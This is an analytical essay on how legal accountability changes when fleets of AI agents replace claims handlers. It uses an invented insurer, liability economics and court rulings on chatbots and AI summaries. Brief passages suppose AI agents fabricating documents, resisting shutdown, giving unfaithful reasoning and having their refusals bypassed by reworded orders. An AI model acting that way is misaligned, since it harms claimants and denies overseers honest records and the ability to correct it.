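# Individual accountability when AI agent fleets replace employees

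## How individual workers are held to account, and what an agent fleet takes away

Individual accountability means that when someone does a job badly or unlawfully, that person can be penalised as well as the employer. The person harmed can sue the worker, the employer can dismiss the worker, a regulator can revoke their licence, and in serious cases a prosecutor can charge them. Companies have begun to give some of their employees' work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human review. An agent fleet is a large number of these agents that together do work that a group of employees used to do. An AI agent has no savings or career to lose and cannot go to prison, so a penalty that a worker would once have faced now falls on the company or on one of the few people still involved, or nobody is penalised.

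The running example is an invented insurer with 200 claims handlers, who read claims, check them against the policy, decide what to pay and write to the claimant. The insurer replaces all 200 with a fleet of AI agents running on one vendor's model. Both before and after the switch, careless handling gives each caseload a 1% chance a year of causing claimants a $100,000 loss, where a caseload is the share of claims one handler had before the switch. The expected loss is $1,000 a year per caseload and $200,000 a year for the department, with an average of two caseloads causing a loss each year. Real agents might be much more or less careful than people, but the example holds the error rate fixed to isolate the question of who answers for the errors.

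### Five channels that reach a handler

A human claims handler who skips a document and wrongly turns down a claim for a house fire can be held to account through five channels: personal liability in tort, dismissal and the resulting loss of reputation, a professional licence, prosecution, and the handler's own power to refuse or report an order.

A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence or fraud, for which a court can award damages. US courts take many of their rules on agents, meaning people who act for others, from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law by a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under its section 7.01, a worker who commits a tort is liable to the person harmed, whether or not the employer is also liable. Business Law Today, an American Bar Association magazine, gives the example of a driver who carelessly causes a crash while on company business.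 Following orders is no defence under the Georgia Code's *Individual Liability of Agent by Undertaking, When Exceeding Authority, and for Tort* (2020), which makes agents liable for their own torts "whether acting by command of his principal or not".

The case for individual liability is weaker for claims handlers than for drivers. Negligence requires a duty of care, and courts in a number of US states have held that an adjuster owes the policyholder no duty separate from the insurer's. The invented insurer operates in a jurisdiction that does impose this duty on handlers. Elsewhere, a handler who lies is more likely to be liable in tort than one who is careless.

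The family with the burnt house will want to sue the insurer too, because it has the money. Vicarious liability (*respondeat superior*) lets them do so without proving that the insurer did anything wrong. Under section 7.07 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an employer is liable for a tort that an employee commits within the scope of employment. That scope covers assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control, but not an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

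Vicarious liability makes the employer liable, but the worker remains liable too. According to a business-law textbook from Saylor Academy, the worker must reimburse an employer that has paid the damages, unless the employer authorised the wrong. Few employers try to collect, and few handlers could pay $100,000 if they did, which affects how much personal liability deters workers.

Handlers probably think about dismissal more than any other penalty. It is the only formal penalty that routinely applies to small mistakes, because it doesn't require a court case or a $100,000 loss. A manager who reads a few files and dislikes the handler's work can start the process, and a bad reference may then make it harder for the handler to get a job at another insurer.

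Licensing lets a regulator, rather than the employer, decide whether a worker can stay in an occupation. Texas and Florida license the adjusters whom insurers employ, while some other states do not. If a regulator revokes an adjuster's licence, the adjuster can no longer do that job in that state, even if the employer was very happy with the adjuster's results.

Claims handlers are rarely prosecuted for carelessness. But a handler who forges a signature or approves false claims for a friend has committed a crime, and the prosecutor can charge the handler whether or not the insurer is also charged. An employer can pay a handler's damages and sometimes their legal fees, but the handler has to serve any sentence personally.

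The remaining channel runs the other way, from the handler to the employer. Suppose the insurer is short of cash and tells the department to reject every tenth valid claim. Section 8.09 of the American Law Institute's Restatement limits an agent's duty of obedience to lawful instructions, so a handler who refuses breaks no duty to the insurer. The handler may still lose the job, and whistleblower statutes protect only some reports to regulators. But the scheme needs most of 200 people to go along with it and all of them to keep quiet. If each had a one-in-fifty chance of reporting it, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one report would be about 98%. The true figure would be lower, because people are less likely to report when their colleagues stay silent, but it would still be high enough to worry an executive.

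### How a fleet is built

The replacement department is built on a single AI model. The developer is the company that makes the model. The vendor supplies the agents, or the model they run on, to the insurer. The vendor may be the developer itself, or a company that buys in a model and builds claims software around it. The deployer is the insurer, which uses the agents in its own business. In the partnership that the German insurance group Allianz announced with Anthropic in January 2026, Allianz is the deployer and Anthropic is the developer.

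*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) contrasts language models that work as "copilots", producing content on request, with agents that work as "autopilots". A user gives the agent a goal, and the agent makes a plan and carries it out using external tools such as browsers and spreadsheets. A claims agent's tools would be the policy database, the letter template and the payment system. The agent consists of little more than a model, instructions, tools and a record of the task so far. Starting another copy costs little beyond the computing time, so the fleet need not consist of 200 permanent agents, each resembling an individual employee. A copy might start when a claim arrives and stop when the claim closes, with forty running on a quiet Sunday and five thousand after a storm.

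Agents also direct other agents. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a small example, Project Nemo, which has handled claims in Australia for spoiled food, up to 500 Australian dollars, since July 2025. A planner agent starts the workflow and a cyber agent monitors data security. Other agents check the cover, the weather and signs of fraud, and a payout agent calculates the amount. An audit agent then writes up the decisions for a human, who decides whether to pay. The process takes less than five minutes from filing to that final review.

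Nemo's seven roles are fixed, but other systems create helpers during a task. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that can direct a swarm of up to 100 sub-agents, and notes that even a "single" agent is often an ensemble of instances running on several models. Helpers may disappear when the task ends, which makes it hard to establish later which of them did what.

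What an agent can do to a claimant depends largely on its permissions, such as which files it can open, how much it can pay without a human's approval, and whether it can start other agents. Someone at the deployer, here the insurer, chose most of these limits. The developer or vendor also has influence, some of it hidden. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer that uses system prompts (standing instructions to the model) to configure a shopping agent to favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. The shopper never sees these prompts. The legal scholar Christina Lee calls such developers "shadow principals".

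Agents that share a model and configuration can also easily make the same mistake at the same time, which is called a correlated failure. One misreading of a policy clause could affect two hundred caseloads in a morning, whereas two hundred people would not usually all misread the same clause at once. The average loss at the invented insurer could stay at $200,000 a year even if the bad caseloads came all at once rather than two at a time.

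The word "agent" can be confusing here because it already has a legal meaning. A legal agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute defines the relationship in section 1.01 as one between persons who both consent to it. A company counts as a person under this definition but software does not, so an AI agent is not the insurer's legal agent. It is not an employee either, because section 7.07 treats employees as one kind of legal agent. The helpers that an AI agent starts are not "subagents", because section 3.15 reserves that term for persons as well.

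Read literally, vicarious liability does not apply when an agent fleet mishandles a claim, because no employee has committed a tort. Courts could still hold the insurer liable on other grounds.

### Replacement so far

Many companies have cut jobs and credited AI, but a case as clear-cut as the invented insurer's is hard to find. The closest is from 2025, when Salesforce, a business software company, went from 9,000 support staff to roughly 5,000 after deploying its own AI agents, according to Digital Watch's *Salesforce cuts 4,000 support jobs as AI handles half of customer queries*. Salesforce says some of those people moved to other work inside the company, so the 4,000 figure counts support jobs, not people put out of work. The jobs are what matter for accountability, because there is no longer an employee in those posts who can be held to account for mishandling a customer's case.

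The closest match to the example in 2026 is Allianz Partners, the group's travel insurance and assistance arm. Its chief executive confirmed in July that it would cut 1,500 to 1,800 positions across Europe, out of more than 22,000, through severance agreements, early retirement and similar routes (*Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs*, Claims Journal, 2026). About 14,000 of the unit's staff handle customer enquiries and claims by phone, according to *Allianz confirms hundreds of job cuts as AI reshapes insurance* (Sellers, 2026). The company cited AI as a reason but did not specify AI agents. The link to agents comes from a vendor, Otera, which says in *Allianz Partners transforms claims, targeting €300M in profit uplift* that its agents run claims there from first notice to settlement, including payment, and that only a small number of complex cases go to human specialists. That would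 closely match the invented insurer, but the source is marketing copy and does not establish that Otera's agents took over the jobs being cut.

At ServiceNow, another business software company, AI agents reportedly took the place of new hires rather than existing employees. Its chief executive, Bill McDermott, credited the agents with saving 6,000 jobs in 2026, meaning hires the company did not make. He said headcount stayed flat and nobody lost a job because of AI. Kobie (2026), in *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount*, pointed out that the company had grown by fewer than 3,000 people the year before, and that McDermott did not explain where the 6,000 came from. The number is somewhat suspect, but a post that a company never fills removes a potential defendant just as a redundancy does, and without any announcement.

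Most employers have not gone this far. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 275 service and support leaders by the research firm Gartner. In it, 21% said their organisations had cut human agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7%. If the other organisations made no such cuts and all the organisations were the same size, the average cut across the whole survey would be about 3.5%.

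### Who is left to penalise

When the fleet wrongly turns down the house-fire claim, the family can still sue the insurer, and perhaps the vendor. They cannot sue the AI agent, which is not a legal person and owns nothing. The engineer who set the payment limits, the manager who oversees the fleet, and a few others like them are still liable under tort law for their own carelessness. That carelessness would be hard to prove, because neither the engineer nor the manager saw the claim. Under the Georgia Code, someone acting as a principal's agent is also not responsible for the negligence of an "underservant" employed on the principal's behalf. If a court treated the fleet as analogous to underservants, the manager would be liable for bad supervision or set-up, but not for the bad decision itself.

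Where a human signs off each claim, there is still a person to sue or dismiss. Allianz says that in Project Nemo payout decisions are "never automated" and a claims professional has ultimate responsibility. But that professional works from a summary that an AI agent wrote, in a process designed for speed, and a reviewer who approves a plausible summary has not obviously been careless. Deployers also choose, product by product, whether to keep a person in this role, and Allianz does not do so for every claim. Its *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of claims in German pet insurance in 2025.

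Dismissal has no good equivalent for an agent. The insurer can shut down the copy that made the mistake, but the next copy runs on the same model with the same instructions. It can instead correct the instructions, which is faster than retraining 200 people because one correction reaches every caseload by the afternoon. But this only fixes mistakes somebody has noticed, and it gives agents no reason to take care over the rest. Kolt doubts that conventional incentives and monitoring will work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. The insurer can also drop the vendor, which would hurt the vendor, but moving 200 caseloads to a new supplier would hurt the insurer too, so it is unlikely to do this over one bad file.

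When agents replace licensed claims handlers, the regulator can still act against the insurer's licence but has no handlers' licences to revoke. Suspending the insurer's authorisation stops the whole business, including for customers with valid claims, so no sensible regulator would do it over one careless rejection. Fines are more usable, but the company pays them. Unless a licensed adjuster still signs the decisions and can lose their licence, the regulator has no penalty between fining the company and closing it.

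Prosecutors lose less when a human planned the crime than when nobody did. An executive who instructs the fleet to reject every tenth valid claim has recorded the scheme in a configuration file, and may be easier to convict than one who dropped hints to 200 people. But if an AI agent fabricates a document to close a case, and no human asked for it or knew of it, a prosecutor will struggle to find anyone with the state of mind that most serious offences require.

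Employees can also refuse an order to reject valid claims. A fleet might refuse too, because developers train models to turn down some unlawful requests. But the copies share their training and tend to respond alike, so wording that gets past one will probably get past the rest. The insurer can also reword the order and try again on fresh copies that have no memory of the first attempt, which it couldn't do with a department of people. By default, none of the copies will report the order to the regulator afterwards, so any report would have to come from the humans who know about it, perhaps five people. If each is as likely to report it as each of the handlers was, the chance that anyone does falls from 98% to about 10%.

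## What penalties on workers add to penalties on firms

If the insurer pays for every loss its claims department causes, it already has a reason to make the handlers careful. It can also judge their work better than a court can, so it is not obvious why anyone should penalise the handlers too. Economists have studied this question since the early 1980s, and their answer helps show how much deterrence is lost when an agent fleet replaces the handlers.

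### When it does not matter who is liable

If a handler can pay $100,000 and the law makes only the handler liable for mishandled claims, the expected cost is $1,000 a year. The handler will therefore want either $1,000 more in pay or a promise that the insurer will cover any judgment. If the law makes the insurer liable instead, the insurer can offer the handler $1,000 more in pay in return for a promise to reimburse it. The two sides can thus choose whichever arrangement suits them, regardless of whom the law makes liable.

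Sykes, in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984), traces the most explicit version of this argument to Kornhauser. It is related to the Coase theorem, which holds that people who can bargain at no cost will reach an efficient outcome whichever of them the law makes liable. Sykes gives two conditions for the argument to hold: the worker can pay any judgment in full, and shifting the cost by contract is cheap.

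Kornhauser (1982), in *An Economic Analysis of the Choice Between Enterprise and Personal Liability*, compared a rule under which only the individual pays with one under which only the enterprise pays. The two rules produce the same level of care in some circumstances, but Kornhauser concluded that in the private sector, making the enterprise pay leads to more care.

### Workers who cannot pay

Suppose a court could collect only $5,000 from a typical handler. If the handler alone were liable, claimants would go unpaid for $95,000 of every $100,000 loss, or $950 a year per caseload and $190,000 a year for the department. Sykes points out that the employer and the worker can split what they save when part of the judgment goes unpaid, so neither has much reason to buy insurance that would pay the victim.

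The standard case for making employers liable is that penalties on workers alone often fail. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, write that most corporate liability would be unnecessary in a world of "savvy and solvent human actors". But workers often lack the money to pay, some do not respond rationally to a small chance of a large penalty, and they are expensive for the state to catch. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, adds what Kornhauser called the problem of "multiple agents". An outsider may know that one of a firm's employees caused the harm but have no affordable way to find out which one, though the firm often can.

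So the insurer should pay, but that makes the handler careful only if the insurer can pass the incentive on, and there is a limit to how much an employer can penalize an employee. *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A careless worker has a 4% chance of causing a $500,000 accident, and a careful one has a 1% chance. Being careful costs the worker the equivalent of $2,000 in effort and prevents $15,000 of expected harm, so it is worthwhile for society.

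The most the firm can do after an accident is withhold the worker's pay, about $32,000. Care lowers the chance of an accident by three percentage points, so it saves the worker about $970 in expected pay, less than half of what care costs them. The worker is therefore careless, the firm expects this, and customers pay a price that covers the extra accidents.

Next, the state adds a $100,000 fine on the worker. The worker now stands to lose about $133,000 in an accident, so taking care is worth $4,000 to them, and the worker takes care. The firm benefits from the fine, even though it has to raise wages to make up for the risk of being fined. Its total cost per worker falls from $50,000 to $38,000 because there are fewer accidents, and to $37,000 if courts subtract the fine from the damages the firm owes.

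The example assumes that the state can collect money from a worker that an employer can't. Polinsky and Shavell argue that the worker will borrow from friends and relatives to pay a criminal fine because a court can jail someone who fails to pay it. Someone who ignores a civil judgment rarely faces jail. Prison also deters people who have no assets to seize.

Increasing the damages on the firm is a poor substitute for penalizing workers. If the firm pays for all the harm, it is already doing what it profitably can to make its workers careful, and charging it more mostly raises its prices. Polinsky and Shavell allow that higher damages make sense when the firm often escapes liability, and that they might also push a firm to monitor more closely or to pay wages that workers would be sorry to lose.

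### Carelessness that nobody sees

This would matter much less if employers could observe everything their workers do. Sykes explains that an employer who can easily observe the work can tell workers what to do and dismiss those who don't do it. The penalty can be modest because workers who disobey are certain to face it.

A manager can reread any claims file but not all of them, and a skipped document may leave no sign unless the claimant complains. Polinsky and Shavell note that a worker may also hide a mistake, or belong to a team in which nobody can tell who made it.

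The employer may also avoid monitoring because, although it prevents some wrongdoing, it produces evidence of the rest that a claimant or prosecutor can use against the firm. Kraakman credits this point to earlier work by Arlen. A firm that is strictly liable, and so pays whether or not it supervised properly, may therefore monitor too little. Hamdani and Klement argue that larger penalties can make this problem worse. They show that the threat of a penalty large enough to destroy a professional firm, as happened to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, might discourage the firm from monitoring for misconduct.

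Arlen and Kraakman's remedy is to set a high penalty and reduce it for firms that monitor, investigate and report. US federal sentencing guidelines have included a version of this since 1991, though Arlen and Kraakman think its incentives are flawed. Such a bargain is useful to prosecutors partly because the firm identifies the employees responsible, and prosecutors can then charge them. An insurer that uses an agent fleet may have no responsible employee to identify.

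### What care is worth to a claims handler

So far, the invented insurer's error rate has been fixed. Suppose instead that a handler can eliminate the 1% risk by checking every document against the policy, which takes effort worth $300 a year to the handler. Checking is worthwhile because it prevents an expected loss of $1,000. The insurer has a 20% chance of catching a careless handler in a given year, and dismissal costs the handler $1,000 in lost pay before the next job. The expected penalty is therefore $200, so a handler who skips the checks comes out $100 ahead. If all 200 handlers skip them, they save $60,000 of effort and cost claimants an expected $200,000.

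If the job also required a licence, that licence would be worth $5,000 to the handler, because other jobs pay less. A careless handler would have a 5% chance a year of losing it, which would add $250 to the expected penalty, for a total of $450. Taking care would then cost the handler less than being careless.

| Expected yearly penalty for carelessness | Amount | Does $300 of care pay? |
|---|---|---|
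| Dismissal only (20% of $1,000) | $200 | No |
| Dismissal and $5,000 in damages (1% of $5,000 more) | $250 | No |
| Dismissal and loss of licence (5% of $5,000 more) | $450 | Yes |

The regulator could do less, because the insurer already supplies $200 of the $300 and any chance above 2% of losing the licence is enough. But the regulator can't just wait for disasters, since a careless caseload produces one only 1% of the time. It has to act on complaints or inspect files, and penalise bad handling even when it did no great harm.

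Damages deter much less, because the handler pays them only after a loss. The threat of a lawsuit would change the handler's decision only if the handler had more than $10,000 that a court could collect and claimants collected it every time.

The insurer could also solve the problem itself, by auditing enough files to catch more than 30% of careless handlers or by paying well enough that dismissal costs them more than $1,500. If it pays for every loss, careful handling saves it $1,000 per caseload, or $700 after it compensates the handler for the effort, so it would spend up to $700 per handler on better supervision. Many real employers could probably fix the problem for less than that, in which case the licence adds little.

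The licence penalty matters more when wronged claimants seldom sue. If the insurer pays for only one loss in four, careful handling saves it $250 per caseload, which is less than the effort costs. It then has no financial reason to want careful handlers and may stop auditing them. The regulator would have to raise the expected licence penalty from $250 to above $300 for the penalty alone to make handlers careful, but it could do that without the insurer's cooperation.

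Individual penalties can also make workers too cautious. Polinsky and Shavell warn that if courts sometimes punish careful workers by mistake, workers will take more care than is worthwhile or avoid useful work altogether. A claims handler afraid of losing a licence might send every routine claim for a second opinion, and claimants would wait longer for their money.

### How much individuals pay in practice

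Sceptics can reply that workers rarely pay damages anyway, so replacing them with AI agents loses less than the theory suggests. The best evidence that workers rarely pay comes from studying the police. Schwartz (2014), in *Police Indemnification*, asked 70 of the largest US law enforcement agencies and 70 smaller ones who had paid when people won civil rights cases against officers between 2006 and 2011. The 44 large and 37 smaller agencies that gave usable answers employed about a fifth of US officers.

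In the large agencies, plaintiffs received money in about 9,225 cases. Officers contributed in about 0.41% of those cases and paid about 0.02% of the more than $730 million that plaintiffs received. In the smaller agencies, no officer paid anything. Governments covered the cost even when they had disciplined or dismissed the officer, when prosecutors had brought charges, and when their own rules prohibited them from paying.

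New York City was one of the few places that made officers contribute to settlements, and the median payment there was $2,125. Schwartz calculated that a New York officer had about a 1 in 308 chance of contributing to one during a 20-year career. Some agencies may have answered from memory, so Schwartz could have missed some payments, but the figures would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to change the conclusion.

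If handlers at the hypothetical insurer paid the same share of losses as these officers, each would pay about 20 cents a year out of an expected loss of $1,000, too little to make anyone check a file more carefully. Sykes cites work from the 1940s and 1950s showing that employers very rarely recover damages from their workers, so the police may not be unusual in paying so little.

Governments sometimes try to make the officer pay, and the results show why claimants want an employer to sue. The Marshall Project's *Who Should Pay Victims of Police Misconduct?* (2025) describes a Denver jury's award of nearly $20 million to six bystanders wounded when police opened fire in a crowded nightlife district. A judge accepted the city's argument that the shooting was negligence rather than a direct constitutional violation, which left the officer alone liable, at least for now. Most officers could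 never pay that much. In Minneapolis, an appeals court let the city refuse to cover five officers accused of using excessive force, because their conduct was a "willful neglect of duty". If more cities did this, victims of the worst conduct would have the hardest time collecting.

The police study measures who pays, not how officers behave, and officers can still lose their jobs. Behaviour is harder to study because otherwise similar people rarely face different liability. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found such a case in the US military health system. Active-duty patients treated in military hospitals could not sue over negligent care, but their family members could, as could anyone treated in a civilian hospital. When hospitals on military bases closed, patients also moved to civilian hospitals for reasons unrelated to their health.

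Frakes and Gruber estimated that spending on hospital stays was about 5% lower when patients could not sue, with no measurable harm to patients. They call the evidence suggestive. It favours the sceptics because it implies that some of the care liability produces is wasted. But it is an imperfect test of personal liability, because family members who sue over treatment in a military hospital sue the federal government, not the doctor. The finding may also not apply to claims handling, because an extra scan may do a patient little good, whereas reading the document that proves a claim is valid helps the claimant a great deal.

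The evidence on bankers points the other way. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied banks in New England between 1867 and 1880. Changes in marital property law had protected a wife's assets from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married afterwards. Two bankers in the same job could therefore have different amounts of family wealth at risk, depending on when they married.

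Banks whose managers had married after the change borrowed more relative to their capital and were more likely to break lending rules. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effect was strongest for bankers whose wives came from wealthy families, as one would expect if the money at stake caused it. The study found no sign that the extra risk-taking led to more investment in the surrounding counties.

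These bankers ran their banks and had a lot of money to lose, so they resemble the insurer's executives more than its claims handlers. The studies suggest that the sceptics are right about damages for ordinary employees, who hardly ever pay them, but less convincing about senior people with money at risk. The police figures also leave out dismissal, loss of a licence and prison, which employers cannot take on for a worker. Replacing the 200 handlers with a fleet mainly removes those penalties.

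### An employer's tools and AI agents

Replacing the handlers with AI agents removes one part of the problem. An agent doesn't get tired or want to leave early, so it doesn't gain the $300 of effort that a handler saves by skipping documents. More thorough checking takes more computing time, which the insurer pays for.

Kolt makes the related point in *Governing AI Agents* that the difficulty with human agents is usually motivation, whereas AI agents often lack competence. An AI customer service agent may misstate a company's policy because the situation is unfamiliar, and no bonus or threat would have helped. The difference is less sharp than it sounds, because penalties also affect how people deal with the limits of their competence. A human handler who doesn't understand a clause has reason to ask a colleague before rejecting the claim, partly for fear of dismissal. The insurer has to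 build the same caution into an AI agent and know in advance where the agent will need it.

Kolt argues that employers' usual tools of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all transfer poorly to AI agents. Incentives such as profit-sharing depend on the worker wanting money, which AI agents do not by default. A developer might be able to train an agent to value its own resources, but Kolt, citing the philosopher Matthew Oliver, warns that this would create a conflict of interest between the agent and the company it works for. Preventing such conflicts is one of the main purposes of the law on human agents.

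If the insurer hired people to recheck every claim the fleet handled, it would lose most of what it saved by replacing the handlers. It could use other AI agents to monitor the fleet instead, but Kolt notes that these can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch, and that people may trust the whole system more than they should.

Kolt also sees some advantages in monitoring AI agents rather than human workers. An AI agent can automatically record its actions in detail, and developers can often read its intermediate reasoning, although that reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. The insurer could log every document that every copy opened, which it could never do with 200 people. It might then detect skipped documents nearly every time, whereas it catches 20% of careless human handlers. But the logs would also be evidence against the insurer, so it has the same reason not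 to keep them that Arlen identified for not monitoring employees.

Enforcement is the weakest of the three, because an AI agent has no money or freedom to lose. Kolt warns that an agent trained to value its freedom might resist being shut down. Arbel and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that AI agents already pursue goals and that a competent agent will avoid harmful conduct if the legal sanction sets those goals back more than the conduct advances them. But the sanction has to fall on the agent that did the harm, and a copy that stops running when its claim closes will be gone before the family whose house burned has found a lawyer.

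## How courts attribute an AI agent's words and acts to the company using it

The family whose house burned can sue the insurer without finding the copy of the AI agent that rejected their claim. The simplest way is to sue under the policy. If it covers the fire, the insurer owes the money no matter who or what read the claim, and the family does not have to prove that anyone was careless. They need another legal route when the loss goes beyond the policy, for example because an agent gave them wrong advice or promised something the policy does not include. A court then has to decide whether the agent's words or acts count as the insurer's.

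### A chatbot and a bereavement fare

The best-known ruling on this question is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrote that passengers who had already travelled could still get the reduced bereavement fare if they filled in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's date. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that passengers could not claim the fare after the trip.

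Moffatt bought full-price tickets both ways and applied for the refund on 17 November. In February an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. But the two sides could not agree on a refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada's argument would also have freed it from responsibility for what its human staff told customers, although the law has long held employers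 responsible for such statements.

Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. The company must owe the customer a duty of care, its statement must be untrue or misleading, it must have made the statement negligently, the customer must have reasonably relied on it, and that reliance must have caused a loss. The negligence element might raise the question of who did what. On that element, Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and noted that the airline did not explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another.

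So the tribunal did not need to identify who had made the mistake. Perhaps someone wrote a bad answer, or changed the refund policy and forgot to update the chatbot, and that person may have worked for a supplier. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked. If a telephone agent had given the same advice, the airline would probably still have had to pay, but a supervisor might have known whom to retrain or dismiss.

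Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to 812.02 Canadian dollars. (The prices listed in the decision actually imply damages of $670.88, because two of the sums are $10 out, both in the airline's favour.)

The decision is famous but carries little legal weight, because the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* describes the tribunal as an online, quasi-judicial body for claims of up to $5,000. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and the airline failed to produce the contract terms it relied on. A better-prepared company with a clear disclaimer might have a stronger defence. Rivers also did not establish whether the chatbot used AI, though the reasoning would apply either way.

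### Google's AI Overviews in German courts

A German court has held a company responsible for an AI system's words without finding that the company had been careless. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested searching for a Munich publisher's name with the German word for "scam". That search produced an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google shows with its search results. The summary began with "yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It tied the publisher to unrelated companies, and the first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

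The publisher and its subsidiary complained by letter, by email and through Google's online form. A search eight days after the first complaint still produced a similar text. On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims (LG München I, 2026).

German courts can order whoever causes an infringement of someone's rights to stop, without proof of fault. But they have required search engines to act only after someone notifies them of an obvious infringement, because search engines mainly point to other people's pages and cannot check them all. The Munich case therefore depended on whether the overview was Google's own statement or a display of other people's statements.

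The court decided that the overview was Google's own content. The overview answered the question in its own words and structure, and even advised readers on what to do. Most importantly, it contained claims that none of the linked pages made. Google had chosen to offer the AI to its users, and only Google could influence the algorithms. The court also pointed out that lighter treatment would leave the publishers less protected, because they could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the claims, and Google would have to act only if the falsehood was obvious.

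Google replied that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court held that a false statement remains actionable even if readers could have disproved it, and added that the overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Rivers had taken a similar view of Air Canada's customers. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the court also gave the overview's opinions less protection than a person's, because an algorithm produced them and they expressed nobody's conviction.

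If Google breaches the order, it faces a fine of up to €250,000 per breach or detention of up to six months, which members of its management would serve. Detention over a search summary is unlikely, but the order does expose managers to a personal penalty for ignoring the court, though not for the original mistake.

The ruling is a first-instance judgment in interim proceedings. It gives the publishers an injunction but not damages, which normally require fault under German law. Google said on 12 June that it would appeal and described the case as being about "specific and narrow errors", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026).

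Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court classified the overviews differently. A perfume company wanted to stop Google's AI texts from naming the company's brands alongside cheap imitations. LG Berlin II (2026) refused, also in interim proceedings. It held that an ordinary user sees the AI text as a new format for search results, that Google does not present the text as its own content, and that Google does not steer what it contains.

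A later court could follow both the Berlin and Munich decisions without contradicting itself, although The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* calls the Berlin decision the opposite conclusion and expects Google to cite it in the appeal. The two courts disagree about how much control Google has. But the Berlin court was deciding whether Google had used a trademark in its own commercial communication, which is a narrower question than whether it had made a false statement. The Berlin texts summarised comparisons that appeared on other websites, while the Munich overview invented a connection. The perfume company in the Berlin case had also made clear that it was not accusing Google of failing to act after a warning.

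At least one other court has since followed Munich. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes an interim order the Aachen Regional Court made on 24 September. Google's conversational AI Mode had confused a doctor with another former professor and attributed that person's criminal conviction to the doctor. Google twice refused to correct the error. The court found that checking would have been easy, because Google's AI would have detected the error if Google had given it the doctor's objections. Like the Munich and Berlin decisions, this order comes from a regional court and does not bind other courts.

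Google both built its AI and offered it to the public, whereas the hypothetical insurer uses a vendor's model and could argue that it does not control the algorithms. But the insurer chose to use the agents, gave them instructions and let them write in its name. A policyholder who gets a rejection letter on the insurer's letterhead has even less reason than a search engine user to attribute the words to anyone else. A court that accepted the Munich court's reasoning would probably treat the letter as the insurer's own statement.

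### Agents that make promises and contracts

These rulings all concern false or unwanted statements, but claims agents also make offers. Suppose an agent tells the family that the insurer will pay for six months in a hotel, when the insurer's internal limit is two. The family books the hotel, and the insurer refuses to pay for the last four months.

If a human handler had made the promise, the family could rely on apparent authority. Under section 2.03 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, a company is bound when a customer reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for it and that belief is traceable to something the company itself said or did. Giving the handler a job title and a company email address could be enough. The internal limit would not matter unless the family knew about it.

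It is less clear that an AI agent can have apparent authority, because it is not a legal agent. A comment in the same Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. This may not hurt the family much, because a promise made with an instrument is still the insurer's promise, like one printed on its forms.

On either theory, the customer's belief must be reasonable. Someone who tricks the agent into offering a million dollars for a broken window could not hold the insurer to it. A customer who has read a clear notice that a human must confirm any offer above $10,000 probably could not enforce a larger offer that no human confirmed. Such a notice is an easy way for a deployer to limit what its agents can commit it to, provided customers see it.

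Legislatures dealt with part of the problem before AI agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has enacted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Section 14 lets these programs form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed the terms. If a claims agent offers the family $60,000 to settle and they accept online, the insurer cannot get out of the settlement just because no employee saw the offer.

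The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, but only where the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", so courts must decide attribution under other law. Both statutes are binding where they apply, but they deal with whether a contract is valid and do not make anyone liable for careless handling.

Suppose the insurer says that the agent should have offered $6,000 but added a zero by mistake. Courts usually ask whether the other side knew or should have known about the mistake. If the family had no reason to suspect one, the insurer would probably have to pay. The question is harder if the family's own AI agent accepted the offer without telling them the amount.

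Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on trades made by software on both sides in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. The majority looked at the state of mind of the person who had programmed B2C2's software, found that the programmer did not know of a mistake that would void the contracts, and held Quoine liable for breach of contract.

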